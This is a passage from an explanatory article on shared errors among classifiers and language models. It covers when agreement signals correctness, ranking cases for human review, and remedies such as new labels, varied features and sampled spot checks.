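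A single model can also repeat the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers, with 50 attempts at each question in each run. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test, and AIME, a mathematics competition. The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which are much weaker than those of late 2026.

For 77% of GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts. It was wrong on 48% of these high-agreement questions and 52% of all questions, so keeping only the consistent answers lowered the error rate by just four percentage points. Agreement was a better signal for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it was prompted to reason step by step. It was wrong on 28% of its high-agreement questions and 42% of all questions.

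Part of the consistency came from the order of the answer options rather than the science. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of questions. Repeated attempts can share a bias toward an option's position, just as image classifiers can share a reliance on the background.

### How far this carries over to few-shot classifiers

The false-agreement formula applies to any two classifiers, but the percentages measured on language models don't transfer to few-shot hypotheses. Language models from different companies have different architectures and partly different training data. Few-shot hypotheses usually share all their labelled examples and often a pretrained network, so their errors may well be more correlated. Training them to differ could reduce that correlation.

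The probes are the closest parallel, because a probe is a simple classifier on fixed features, like many few-shot classifiers. But in most of the tests, the two probes in a pair used features from different networks and were trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled claims. When Gorbett and colleagues fitted the two probes on separate halves of the training data, the error correlation fell by only 0.04 for one type of probe and didn't fall for the other. Sharing training data would probably matter far more with only ten examples, since each example influences the result much more.

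Image classifiers can make many of the same mistakes. Jiang and colleagues' networks, trained on photographs, had a 72% error rate on sketches and disagreed on 25% of them. Both networks could therefore have been right on at most 28% of the sketches, so they gave the same wrong label to at least 47%. This means at least 63% of the labels they agreed on were wrong. The networks had many training photographs, so the failure came from the change of style and the features they had learned, not from a shortage of examples.

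### Can agreement still rank cases by risk?

Defenders of agreement can reply that it may be enough for unanimous predictions to be safer than disputed ones, so that people can review the riskiest cases first. This is a reasonable standard, and agreement often meets it. For two classifiers with 10% error rates and a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, one chosen at random is wrong on half of the disputed inputs but only 4.8% of the agreed ones.

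The language-model results give the reply some support. In all 12 of Ding's combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, more consistent answers were more likely to be right. The rank correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ordering. The weakest was for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, where most answers were so consistent that their scores barely differed.

Disagreement can also remain useful for ranking inputs when its overall level falls. In Kirsch's digit experiments, wider networks disagreed less overall, but their disagreement scores separated digits from pictures of clothing slightly better.

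Ranking inputs on which every hypothesis agrees requires another score. Gorbett and colleagues used the margin, which is the distance between the less confident probe's probability and one half. For a random pair of claims that both probes accepted, one false and one true, the false claim has the smaller margin 71% or 77% of the time, depending on the type of probe, compared with 50% by chance. Among the 10% of jointly accepted claims with the smallest margins, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. Reviewing that tenth would find only about a quarter of the false claims that both probes accepted.

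The second model added little to this ranking. The more accurate probe's margin alone did slightly better than the combined score, although identifying that probe requires labels. A probe trained to recognise true claims ranked the shared errors better than a classifier trained specifically to find them. Improving a probe at the task itself seems to help more than examining the agreement more closely.

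In some settings, even ranking inputs by disagreement fails. Fellaji and Pennerath used disagreement to separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, a kind of image the networks had never seen. Large networks trained on little data did worse than chance because they disagreed less about the house numbers than about the CIFAR-10 images. A review queue based on that score would tend to put the unfamiliar images last.

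A good ranking also doesn't show how much risk remains. The tenth of a hospital's scans ranked safest could have an error rate of 1% or 30% with the same ranking, so the hospital can't tell from the ranking which scans it can leave unchecked.

### Matching the remedy to the source

Using new random seeds does not address any of the sources described above. The table gives a remedy for each source and lists wrong labels separately because they need a different remedy.

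| Source of shared error | Remedy | What the remedy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that omit a group or contain an accidental pattern | Label new examples, including some from neglected groups | Access to inputs unlike the original ones |
| Wrong labels | Have a second person label some of the examples | A person who doesn't make the same mistake |
| Features that omit what matters | Add a network pretrained on other data, or a new measurement | Features that contain the missing information |
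| Preference for simple rules | Train hypotheses to differ | Unlabelled inputs that break the pattern |
| No right rule in the class | Use a larger or different class | Enough labels to choose within it |

Varied final layers can use the same features differently, but they can't restore information those features lack, so the hypotheses can still share mistakes. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) trained several final layers on a fixed language network and forced their weights to differ. A measure of weight diversity rose from 0.21 to 0.91, accuracy did not fall, and the ensemble's uncertainty scores improved. But the paper's more elaborate method lost the advantage it had shown on image features, which the paper attributes to the quality of the language features.

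Widening the hypothesis class exposes some shared errors as disagreements, but the learner also has to withhold more answers or request more labels. Suppose all the positive faces in the training images wore earrings, none of the negative ones did, and the hypothesis class now includes rules based on any pair of the four attributes. Six rules then fit the images instead of three. They agree on only six of the 16 combinations of attributes, whereas the original three agreed on five of eight.

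Tieman and Markou offer a way to choose a more varied group of language models without task labels. They measured the structure shared by 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts, using how well pairs of responses compressed together after adjusting for length and the mix of characters. Models whose responses shared less structure were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten other sets of questions. Groups of five models chosen this way produced about 10% fewer wrong majority votes than groups of similar ability. Choosing models whose responses differed in meaning did not reduce shared errors once this structural difference was held fixed. The improvement is useful but modest, and it hasn't been shown for few-shot image classifiers.

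Labelling a random sample of the inputs on which every hypothesis agrees can expose a shared error, whatever its source. If 4.8% of the agreed labels are wrong, 10 random checks have a 39% chance of finding at least one error, and 30 have a 77% chance. Where possible, someone other than the person who labelled the training examples should do the checking. A doctor who misunderstood the disease when labelling the original scans would probably approve the same mistakes in the classifier's answers.
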